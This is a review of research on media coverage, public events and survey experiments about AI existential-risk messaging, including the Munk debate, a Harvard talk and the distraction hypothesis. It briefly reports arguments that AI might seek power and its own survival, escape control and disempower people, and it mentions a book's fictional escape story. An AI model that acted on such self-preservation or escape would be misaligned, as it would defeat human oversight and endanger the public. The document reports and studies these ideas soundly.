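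The studies cover different countries and outlets, and Barakat counted the people quoted in a newspaper with many reporters on the technology business. The difference between the 33% from 2018 and Barakat's 67% therefore doesn't show that industry's share doubled in six years.

The share of coverage that mentions risk also depends on which articles are counted. The roughly 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk are 7.2% of those that described a harm, but 2.8% of all the AI articles whose text the researchers could download. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses an even wider base of 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles on every subject, and about 2% of them contain both a word for AI and a word for risk. That 2% covers risks of all kinds and may include articles in which the risk has nothing to do with AI.

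### Do the media exaggerate doom or repeat hype?

People who work on AI often complain that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, once called coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, describes an "AI panic" in which reporters play up the risk of extinction. She also holds a version of the distraction hypothesis.

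Nielsen describes both complaints but thinks the opposite problem, that reporters take industry's claims at face value, is larger. He cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant, and Canadian research that found very few critical voices. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a special issue of an academic journal, blames journalism's own norms as well as technology leaders' promises.

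The counts do not support the claim that doom dominated the news, at least up to October 2024. Even among articles about the harms of AI, more than nine in ten did not mention existential risk. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists were more concerned with tangible, present risks than with the dangers of superintelligence. Weiss-Blatt could still be right about particular outlets or weeks. The share of articles also does not measure prominence, since one front-page story about extinction may reach more people than twenty short reports on biased software. In the sample collected by Ryazanov and colleagues, the amount of AI news grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's launch, so a subject could keep the same small share and still appear about six times as often.

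The evidence better supports the complaint that industry supplies many of the people quoted than the claim that reporters simply pass on its optimism. Of the 208 US articles from 2021–22, 46% presented AI's benefits as outweighing its drawbacks and 37% did the reverse. Extravagant promises were rare and usually ran to a sentence or two linked to someone with a stake in the product. More articles said AI had disappointed than made such promises. Most of the research Nielsen cites also predates ChatGPT, and the language of danger became more common after its release.

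Piper and Pearman's results help explain why Americans in the industry may feel under attack. Among articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024, 33.1% were negative in North American outlets, compared with 13–15% in Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. But in a comparison group of articles that were not mainly about AI, 40.8% of those from North American outlets were negative. North American stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for the difference in tone. Much of the caution is therefore associated with a more negative tone in North American news generally. However, the comparison group was not a random sample of other news, because all its articles came from a search for "AI".

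People who make either complaint also tend to assume that company sources are optimistic. When Altman or Amodei warns of catastrophe, a coder would record an industry source and an existential risk in the same article. None of these studies reports who was speaking when existential risk came up, so they cannot show how much coverage of it began with developers. Counting those speakers would be more useful for judging developers' influence than another count of sources or risks alone.

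Magalhães faults even critical reporters. He argues that they have served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. A frightening article can serve those interests as easily as an enthusiastic one if it presents the future as something only the companies can decide.

### Who pays for AI journalism

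Philanthropists who worry about AI pay for some of the reporting on it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in established newsrooms for about nine months and covers their pay. It has supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the center's funders, including Coefficient Giving, a large supporter of AI safety research, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

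In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. According to Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the reporter's salary came from an organisation the institute helps to fund. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC had disclosed the connection. OpenAI declined to comment for Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The conflict of interest was real, and disclosure let readers consider it, but neither fact shows whether the story was accurate.

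Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what its fellows write, and that it selects them for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a newsletter hostile to AI safety campaigners, argues that the firewall is irrelevant because a funder who chooses which reporters and proposals to pay for doesn't need to edit anyone's copy.

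That argument is stronger than the charge that donors dictate stories, because it doesn't depend on donors giving secret instructions. Tarbell's partial reply is that a panel of experienced journalists judges applications for its reporting grants, and donors have no say in editorial decisions. According to Creative Writing News, the panel includes an editor at *The Wall Street Journal* and a former managing editor at Axios. But another member edits *Transformer*, which is a Tarbell project, and Tarbell chooses the six subject areas in which it invites proposals.

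AI developers also fund journalism. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that the two companies agreed to pay for AI projects at five US metropolitan news organisations. The Lenfest Institute (2025) later added five more, including ProPublica and the owner of *The Boston Globe*. The new members' projects are meant to attract subscribers and sort tips from readers, so the companies are not paying for coverage of themselves. Critics worry more about journalism's dependence on technology companies. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, says these companies have tended to concentrate their funding where they faced the most pressure from regulators. It adds that OpenAI now funds journalism and signs deals for access to publishers' data.

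OpenAI bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business, on 2 April 2026. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2026) published, the executive Fidji Simo praised the show's "strong editorial instincts". Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that the show will keep its editorial independence and that Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". The Next Web (2026) reports that the show's staff choose their own guests but answer to Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive and former political strategist. Altman has known one of the hosts, John Coogan, for more than a decade and backed his first company.

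Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, called the promise of independence irrelevant. Marketing Edge quotes him asking whether anyone could imagine TBPN "doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI", which was never in the show's character. On his view, OpenAI would not need to interfere, because it bought a friendly programme. A Fortune commentary (2026) argues instead that ownership does not matter if the owner is committed to editorial quality and employs people who know how to run a media business. Researchers could test part of this dispute through content analysis, comparing the show's guests and its questions about OpenAI before and after the sale. In the same way, they could compare articles by Tarbell fellows with those of colleagues on the same beat.

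## Debates, panels, books and films measured before and after

Studies of news coverage count what journalists publish, not how readers respond. The organisers of a live event can measure the audience's views directly by asking the same question at the start and the end. A debate in Toronto in June 2023 and a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026 both produced before-and-after figures on AI existential risk.

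### The Munk Debate

Munk Debates, a Canadian series, puts two speakers on each side of a motion. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains votes wins, even if it is still in the minority. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Yann LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

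The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four before they went on stage, and The Hub (2023) published the conversations. Tegmark described three routes to disaster: loss of control, misuse and gradual disempowerment. He compared loss of control to people wiping out species by clearing rainforest for money. Gradual disempowerment would happen as companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. Bengio argued that AI would seek power, starting with its own survival. He did not know whether AI smarter than people was three years away or thirty, but thought preparations had to start either way.

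LeCun called safety an engineering problem. He compared asking how to control human-level AI before anyone had invented it to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, and said engineers would not build it if they could not make it safe. He was not very worried about malicious users because "the good people" would be more numerous, better funded and equipped with more powerful AI. Mitchell said that AI systems had no desires of their own, and that people imagine minds in them because they use human language. She thought malicious users were the only plausible danger, but trusted society's many layers of protection to stop them.

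### How the format shaped the claim

The motion had no deadline or probability, and it was unclear whether voters should count the precautions that people might take. The last omission mattered most, because two people with the same forecast could have voted on opposite sides. LeCun denied the threat because he expected engineers to prevent it, while Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would prevent it.

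Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set "a high bar". Mitchell accepted that AI could spread disinformation, worsen bias and disrupt economies, so she might have argued on Bengio's side if the motion had been about serious harm. Griffiths defined an existential risk as the end of civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover, but Mitchell replied about extinction, which is a higher bar and so an easier claim to reject.

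The choice of guests affected how moderate each one seemed. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) admits to a heavy bias towards Bengio's side but gives a plausible account of why it did badly. Bengio and Tegmark held almost identical views. LeCun agreed with them that superhuman AI was possible, while Mitchell dismissed the whole subject as science fiction, so LeCun seemed to be the sensible moderate. Von Wendt suggests that a more extreme partner, such as Yudkowsky, would have helped Bengio. This is speculation, since the audience voted for sides, not individual speakers. One reader of the essay thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but moved towards Bengio because he or she already knew LeCun and Mitchell's points.

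LeCun, who worked for Meta, was the only debater employed by an AI developer. He played down the danger, while his two opponents, both academics, warned of it. Mitchell had told Griffiths that claiming to have an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity was "great marketing", but neither of her opponents had such a product to sell. Von Wendt instead raises the suspicion that LeCun was optimistic because of his job.

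Probabilities came across poorly on stage. According to von Wendt, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, and Mitchell would not give a number. Bengio mentioned a range of 10% to 50%, which von Wendt first recorded as the chance of an existential catastrophe. Bengio explained in a comment that the range referred to the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. A moderator can prevent such mistakes by asking what event a figure refers to, by what date, and whose estimate it is.

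### A three-point swing

| | For the motion | Against the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first announced | 61% | 39% |
| After, in the later tally | 64% | 36% |

LeCun and Mitchell officially won the debate with a swing of three percentage points, although almost two thirds of the voters still agreed with their opponents. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they were willing to change their minds.

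The count was unreliable because the electronic voting system failed at the end of the evening. The organisers asked people to vote by email instead, and von Wendt could not find out how many did. He also watched a show of hands in the video and thought the people seated behind the stage were almost evenly split. If 500 people replied, chance alone could have shifted the result by about four points in either direction.

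Reports of the result also vary. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the winners a gain of 4%, perhaps because of rounding. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the votes show just the net swing. If 20 people in every 100 had moved against the motion and 17 in favour, the swing would also have been three points, although 37 had changed sides.

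A more serious problem is that some people may vote only at the start or only at the end. If 60 of 100 people agree with a motion beforehand, and 30 of the 40 who disagree leave before the second vote, agreement rises from 60% to 86% even though nobody has changed their mind.

A much smaller difference in response rates could explain the Munk result. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents answered the email, support would fall from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. The published votes are therefore compatible with a small loss, no change, or a small gain for Bengio and Tegmark.

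### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He summarised its case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. One was that models trained on human writing may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

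*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* focuses on the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. About 180 people were present, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. Kestin and Soares wrote the study, and one of them was measuring how well he had persuaded the audience.

Both surveys contained the same four questions:

1. How likely is it that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies can proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention"?
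2. How confident are you in that answer?
3. Do you agree with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority?
4. What is your occupation or connection with the university?

The second survey also asked how much people had heard about the subject before that day.

The median probability rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose one of seven probability bands, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the next one up, 60–80%. The reported medians are the midpoints of those bands, so a few people crossing the 60% line could account for the whole 20 points. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) stayed in the same band, while 29 went up and 6 went down. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, a split at least this favourable to Soares would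 occur about once in 17,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation.

The people who already knew the subject moved least.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

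One other person had heard nothing at all. The groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers were not just catching up with the others. The fall among experts is based on two people. Respondents also reported their familiarity only after the talk, so those whom Soares had just impressed might have underestimated how much they had known before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%. The newcomers gained the most confidence, after about an hour on the subject. Agreement with the CAIS statement had little room to rise from its starting point of 93% and ended at 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

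### What matched answers can and cannot rule out

Matching removes the error in the example of the 100 voters. Both averages cover the same 89 people, so the difference between them must come from changed answers.

The average rise of 6.4 points covers only people who answered both surveys. Forty others answered only the first, so their reaction to the talk is unknown. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points. For that average to be zero, the forty would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each on average. That is unlikely, but people who found the talk unconvincing may well have been less inclined to stay and answer the second survey.

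The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement, less than half the share in the hall before Soares spoke. The two groups differ in age as well as interest, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Still, neither the 50% at the start nor the 70% at the end is an estimate of public opinion. People who come to hear a warning may also be easier to persuade than those who don't.

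Without a control group, it is hard to say what caused the change. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could guess what the speaker hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time they saw it. The organisers could have created a control group by admitting a random half of those who signed up and sending the other half the same two surveys at the same times. The last survey was at the end of the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week.

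The Harvard and Toronto events cannot show that a lone speaker persuades people and that a debate between equals does not. They took place almost three years apart, with different speakers, audiences and questions, and only one of them has matched answers. Format may still have mattered, because opposing arguments may have cancelled each other out in Toronto, whereas at Harvard Kestin raised objections but Soares had no opponent who was trying to win.

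### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, and it appeared on the *New York Times* best-seller list dated 5 October. They stress that nobody understands how trained models work inside, and compare the field to alchemy. In the middle of the book, they tell a story about a fictional company whose AI escapes and eventually kills everyone.

The book's argument applies to any developer that uses current methods, however careful or well-meaning its managers are. A reader who accepts it has little reason to prefer Anthropic to Meta, or to welcome a company's promise to proceed more slowly. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found the book clear and its conclusions hard to accept, while *New Scientist*'s found it readable but its argument fatally flawed.

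No study has measured readers' views before and after they read the book. The Harvard figures come closest, but they cover an evening with one of its authors, and the survey had no question about whether people had read the book. A place on a best-seller list shows that many people bought the book within a short period, and some of them probably agreed with it already.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell in which Roher, about to become a father, asks what kind of world his child will grow up in. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that the team spoke to about 140 people in advance and that Roher interviewed more than 40 experts for the film. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis took part, while Musk and Zuckerberg declined.

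Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, describe the order of Roher's interviews. He talks first to people who expect catastrophe, then to enthusiasts, and then to a third group that might help him decide between the first two. He concludes that the company heads hold all the power, and talks to them last. This order presents them as the people with the answers, and since Roher interviews them himself, no critic is there to reply.

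The company heads come across as calm. When the conversation turns to having children, Altman says, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." The premiere audience responded with something between a laugh and a gasp. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, quotes Amodei's warning to anyone who hopes to halt AI: "You can't step in front of the train and stop it." Amodei's September 2026 plan also ruled out a halt, but people who watched the film that autumn would not have heard his call for a slowdown.

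Critics disagreed about whether the film was too gentle with the industry. Emily Bender, a linguist who appears in it, and Muldowney complain that it takes "no critical distance" and lets false claims stand, such as the claim that AI generates images "from scratch", when it depends on huge collections of existing images. They prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about the history of AI in which Bender also appears. Silverstein, writing for the festival where both films premiered, accepts that the directors do not judge between their guests, but points out that they cover suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse and the environmental cost of data centers. Of 57 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes, 86% were positive.

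The film reached cinemas in March 2026 and took about $1.3 million, which at $12 a ticket means a little over 100,000 viewers. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced on 15 September that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it, a figure that counts people with access rather than viewers. The center, a campaign group whose founders appear in the film, asked supporters to share it with five people and hold screenings to create "massive public pressure". Its campaign page, *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide and invites viewers to join a movement.

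No published survey compares viewers' opinions before and after the film. Liedtke, a critic, guessed that it would not turn many people into "apocaloptimists", Roher's word for someone who sees both the danger and the promise. Roher sounded less balanced by October, when he said "I'm really scared" in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). Opinion polls cannot isolate the film's effect, because it arrived on Netflix within about a week of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

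## Experiments on what a warning does to its audience

The estimates of Nate Soares's Harvard audience rose, but nobody can say how much of the rise he caused, because the organisers had no comparison group. Researchers create one in a randomised experiment by having a computer randomly assign some people to read a warning and others to read something else or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions.

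### Random assignment and preregistration

People who read articles about extinction from AI may be more worried than people who don't, but this could be because worried people seek out such articles. Experiments rule out this explanation by choosing at random who sees the material. With several hundred people in each group, the groups will be similar in age, politics and even traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance is likely to produce, the material caused the difference.

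Preregistration guards against another error. Researchers usually count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 20 outcomes should therefore expect about one apparent effect even if the message did nothing, and could mislead readers by publishing only that one. Researchers who preregister record their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data, so others can see which tests failed.

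The experiments below measured reactions in a single session, and none of the researchers reports following up with participants. Any effects might have faded within days.

### First reactions to a warning

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans for a preregistered experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing else, a second group also read a mock news article about AI's benefits, and a third read one about its risks. Each article was just over 400 words long and covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

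| Outcome | Benefits article, compared with control | Risks article, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

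The risks article changed opinions of AI two to three times as much as the benefits article did. It had a smaller effect on support for regulation and reduced trust in science by 0.22 points. The published text gives identical figures for support for regulation and trust in science, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The experiment is weaker evidence about warnings of existential risk because its risks article was about serious errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been slightly more patient than the control group.

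A one-sentence warning had less effect in an earlier American experiment, published in the same journal in 2021. Among people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read no such message.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues used more alarming material. Between January and May 2026, they gave 100 Americans excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who passed a reading test became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 for the answers on society and about 37 for those on testing, meaning the answers were that many times more likely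 if opinions had changed than if they hadn't.

The same readers' views on loss of control did not clearly change, and they did not seem to blame developers more for harm done by AI. These results are less secure than those from a randomised comparison, because Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change in those answers.

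The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI that differed in wording. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. Reading humanlike language once seems to matter less than reading an explicit warning of danger, though critics often object that such language exaggerates what AI can do.

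Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. He called this proof that brief explanations can change public opinion. But he had no control group, and he asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Respondents who guessed what he hoped to hear could easily have said it. The differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

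### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They described stories about existential risk as fearmongering, and wanted serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that answers the editorial, also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought claims of an AI apocalypse sounded "closer to a religion than research".

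In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources from its existing problems. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, the linguist who appears in *The AI Doc*, argued that this diversion benefits technology companies. Legislators busy with a hypothetical superintelligence have less time to deal with biased hiring software or the unpaid use of authors' work, so the companies that profit from both face fewer rules.

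*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype about AI and more investment in it. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. For each alleged effect, the paper asks whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. For instance, investment and fear both rose after 2022, but ChatGPT could have caused both. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms, since people may watch a growing industry more closely.

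The hypothesis covers at least two kinds of attention. A member of the public might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction. Or everyone might remain just as worried about biased software while editors, funders and legislators devote their limited space, money and time to extinction. A survey experiment can test the first possibility but not the second.

### Hoes and Gilardi's test

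*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings reduce people's concern about present harms. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

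The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and their opening lines on one subject: AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in subject rather than tone.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several ideas, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The third experiment included all three ratings.

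Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, which gave weaker evidence of a rise. The same headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job loss, was the test of the distraction hypothesis.

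| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 | Not rated | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | Not rated | Not rated | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 | Not rated | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, 1–10 | Not rated | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of these seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if no headline had any effect, they could expect three or four false positives at the 5% threshold, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the 0.18-point rise was clearly significant.

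The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, at 5.1%, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment give a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one but not a smaller one. The experiments also differed in that half of the participants in the second were British, and each participant in it rated one statement per category instead of all of them. Together, the results suggest that a large distraction effect on individuals is unlikely.

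### What the effect means in people

An effect of 0.28 points is hard to picture. Researchers often standardise such a figure by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread:

d = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation

Standard deviations on five-point scales are often about 1.2, which would make d about 0.23 (0.28 ÷ 1.2). If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that reading the headlines would raise the share of people above a given level of concern from 50% to about 59%, or from 10% to about 15% for a higher level.

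The headlines would therefore move about nine in a hundred people past the midpoint and five past the stricter level. That is a large effect for a minute or two of reading, but most people would not cross either level.

### What the experiments leave untested

A person can rate extinction, bias and job loss all at ten out of ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislators have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

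Testing that claim would take different data. Researchers could compare how often newspapers cover discrimination by algorithms in weeks with and without a major story about extinction. They could also track foundations' grants over several years, or the questions legislators ask at hearings. One reason to doubt the claim is that fewer than one in ten articles on AI's harms in the 27-country study mentioned existential risk up to October 2024, so the subject could not have displaced much coverage of other harms. Existential risk may have taken a larger share of attention in the places that matter most for policy, such as official summits.

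People who warn about existential risk have drawn a broader conclusion than the experiments support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result on social media, but takes the phrase as a sign that any bias ran against the finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

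### Fear and hope

Campaigners also disagree about tone, since a frightening article might make readers either act or give up. For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read different versions of an article about AI misuse and loss of control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

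The fear version raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed version and then the hope version. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear version called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of that in the control group. But readers found the fear version less credible, which weakened its effect.

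All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hope version had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly, so the claim in an automated summary below Roniger's post that a hopeful appeal creates greater support is wrong. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, as were people who felt afraid. An article that frightens readers without offering a credible remedy therefore increases support less than it could.

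The fear version most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear and hope versions also slightly increased people's stated intention to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks within six months. Roniger did not check whether they did so.

Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but accepts that they still differ in more than emotion. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on reducing risks to humanity's future, paid for the participants. Roniger was not a neutral observer, since she published the results for people who want to communicate the danger better, but she reported findings that complicate campaigners' work.

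### Jobs and children before extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to talk to the public about AI's effects on everyday life instead of extinction. They base this advice partly on a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

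To find the messages that would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, the researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Because participants had to choose, they could not give every message a high score.

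On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk messages ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other but does not measure how much any of them persuades people. One theme would have finished first and another last whether all 18 messages had moved people to act or none had. There was no control group that saw no message, and participants did not have to sign or write anything. The experiment is therefore not enough to support the advice to avoid mentioning extinction.

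The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided the subject. A biological attack made possible by AI could threaten humanity's survival, but a message about one would count under weapons of mass destruction, a theme that did moderately well. "Existential risk" in this test may therefore mean mainly loss of control and other abstract dangers. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could lower its average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme.

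Trippenbach and his colleagues are advocates. He and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to make the public care about AI risks. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie, the fourth author, works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They do not doubt existential risk, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They hope that concern about jobs and children will produce public demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. Their result counts against the message that persuaded them, which makes simple wishful thinking less likely, but it also supports the kind of campaign their organisations would run.

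Under this strategy, campaigners would use present harms to win support for policies against extinction. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, in which extinction is used to draw attention away from present harms. Someone who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots might not know that its organisers are also worried about extinction.

### Why concern does not always lead to action

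Warnings of catastrophe seem to work in the experiments with control groups but fail in the MaxDiff test. Both results can be right, because the two methods compare a warning with different alternatives. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading nothing, 10 after a message about extinction, and 25 after one about jobs. The extinction message would double signatures in an experiment with a control group, but it would still lose to the jobs message when people had to choose between them.

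Hoes and Gilardi's published results are about beliefs, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would move people to act. A person who raises their estimate of a catastrophe from 1% to 5% may still have no idea what to do about it, consider another problem more urgent, doubt that any law would help, or think that experts should deal with it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk ranked low because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. These tendencies are well documented in other areas, but the message test didn't measure them. The claim that people "don't react well" to warnings of extinction also fits poorly with the experiments in which warnings changed people's opinions.

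Other research also suggests a gap between intention and effort. *When Fear Backfires* describes an experiment on threatening messages posted online, in which participants wrote summaries that others might read. Frightened participants wanted to share more posts, but they wrote fewer words and submitted their summaries sooner. This held for every threatening topic and on both sides of politics. If warnings about AI work the same way, surveys that measure only intentions will overstate what people go on to do.

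Even the most popular themes may not produce much action. In focus groups, people told Trippenbach and his colleagues that they cared about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A popular message about jobs can therefore lead people to look after their own careers rather than contact a legislator.

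Support for a policy does not require fear of catastrophe either. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of American men and women in July and August 2026, whose members continuously recorded their reactions to a script. Participants supported six proposed measures, including a "kill switch" for AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules or that companies would obey them. Because these doubts are about the remedy, more frightening descriptions of AI would not remove them.

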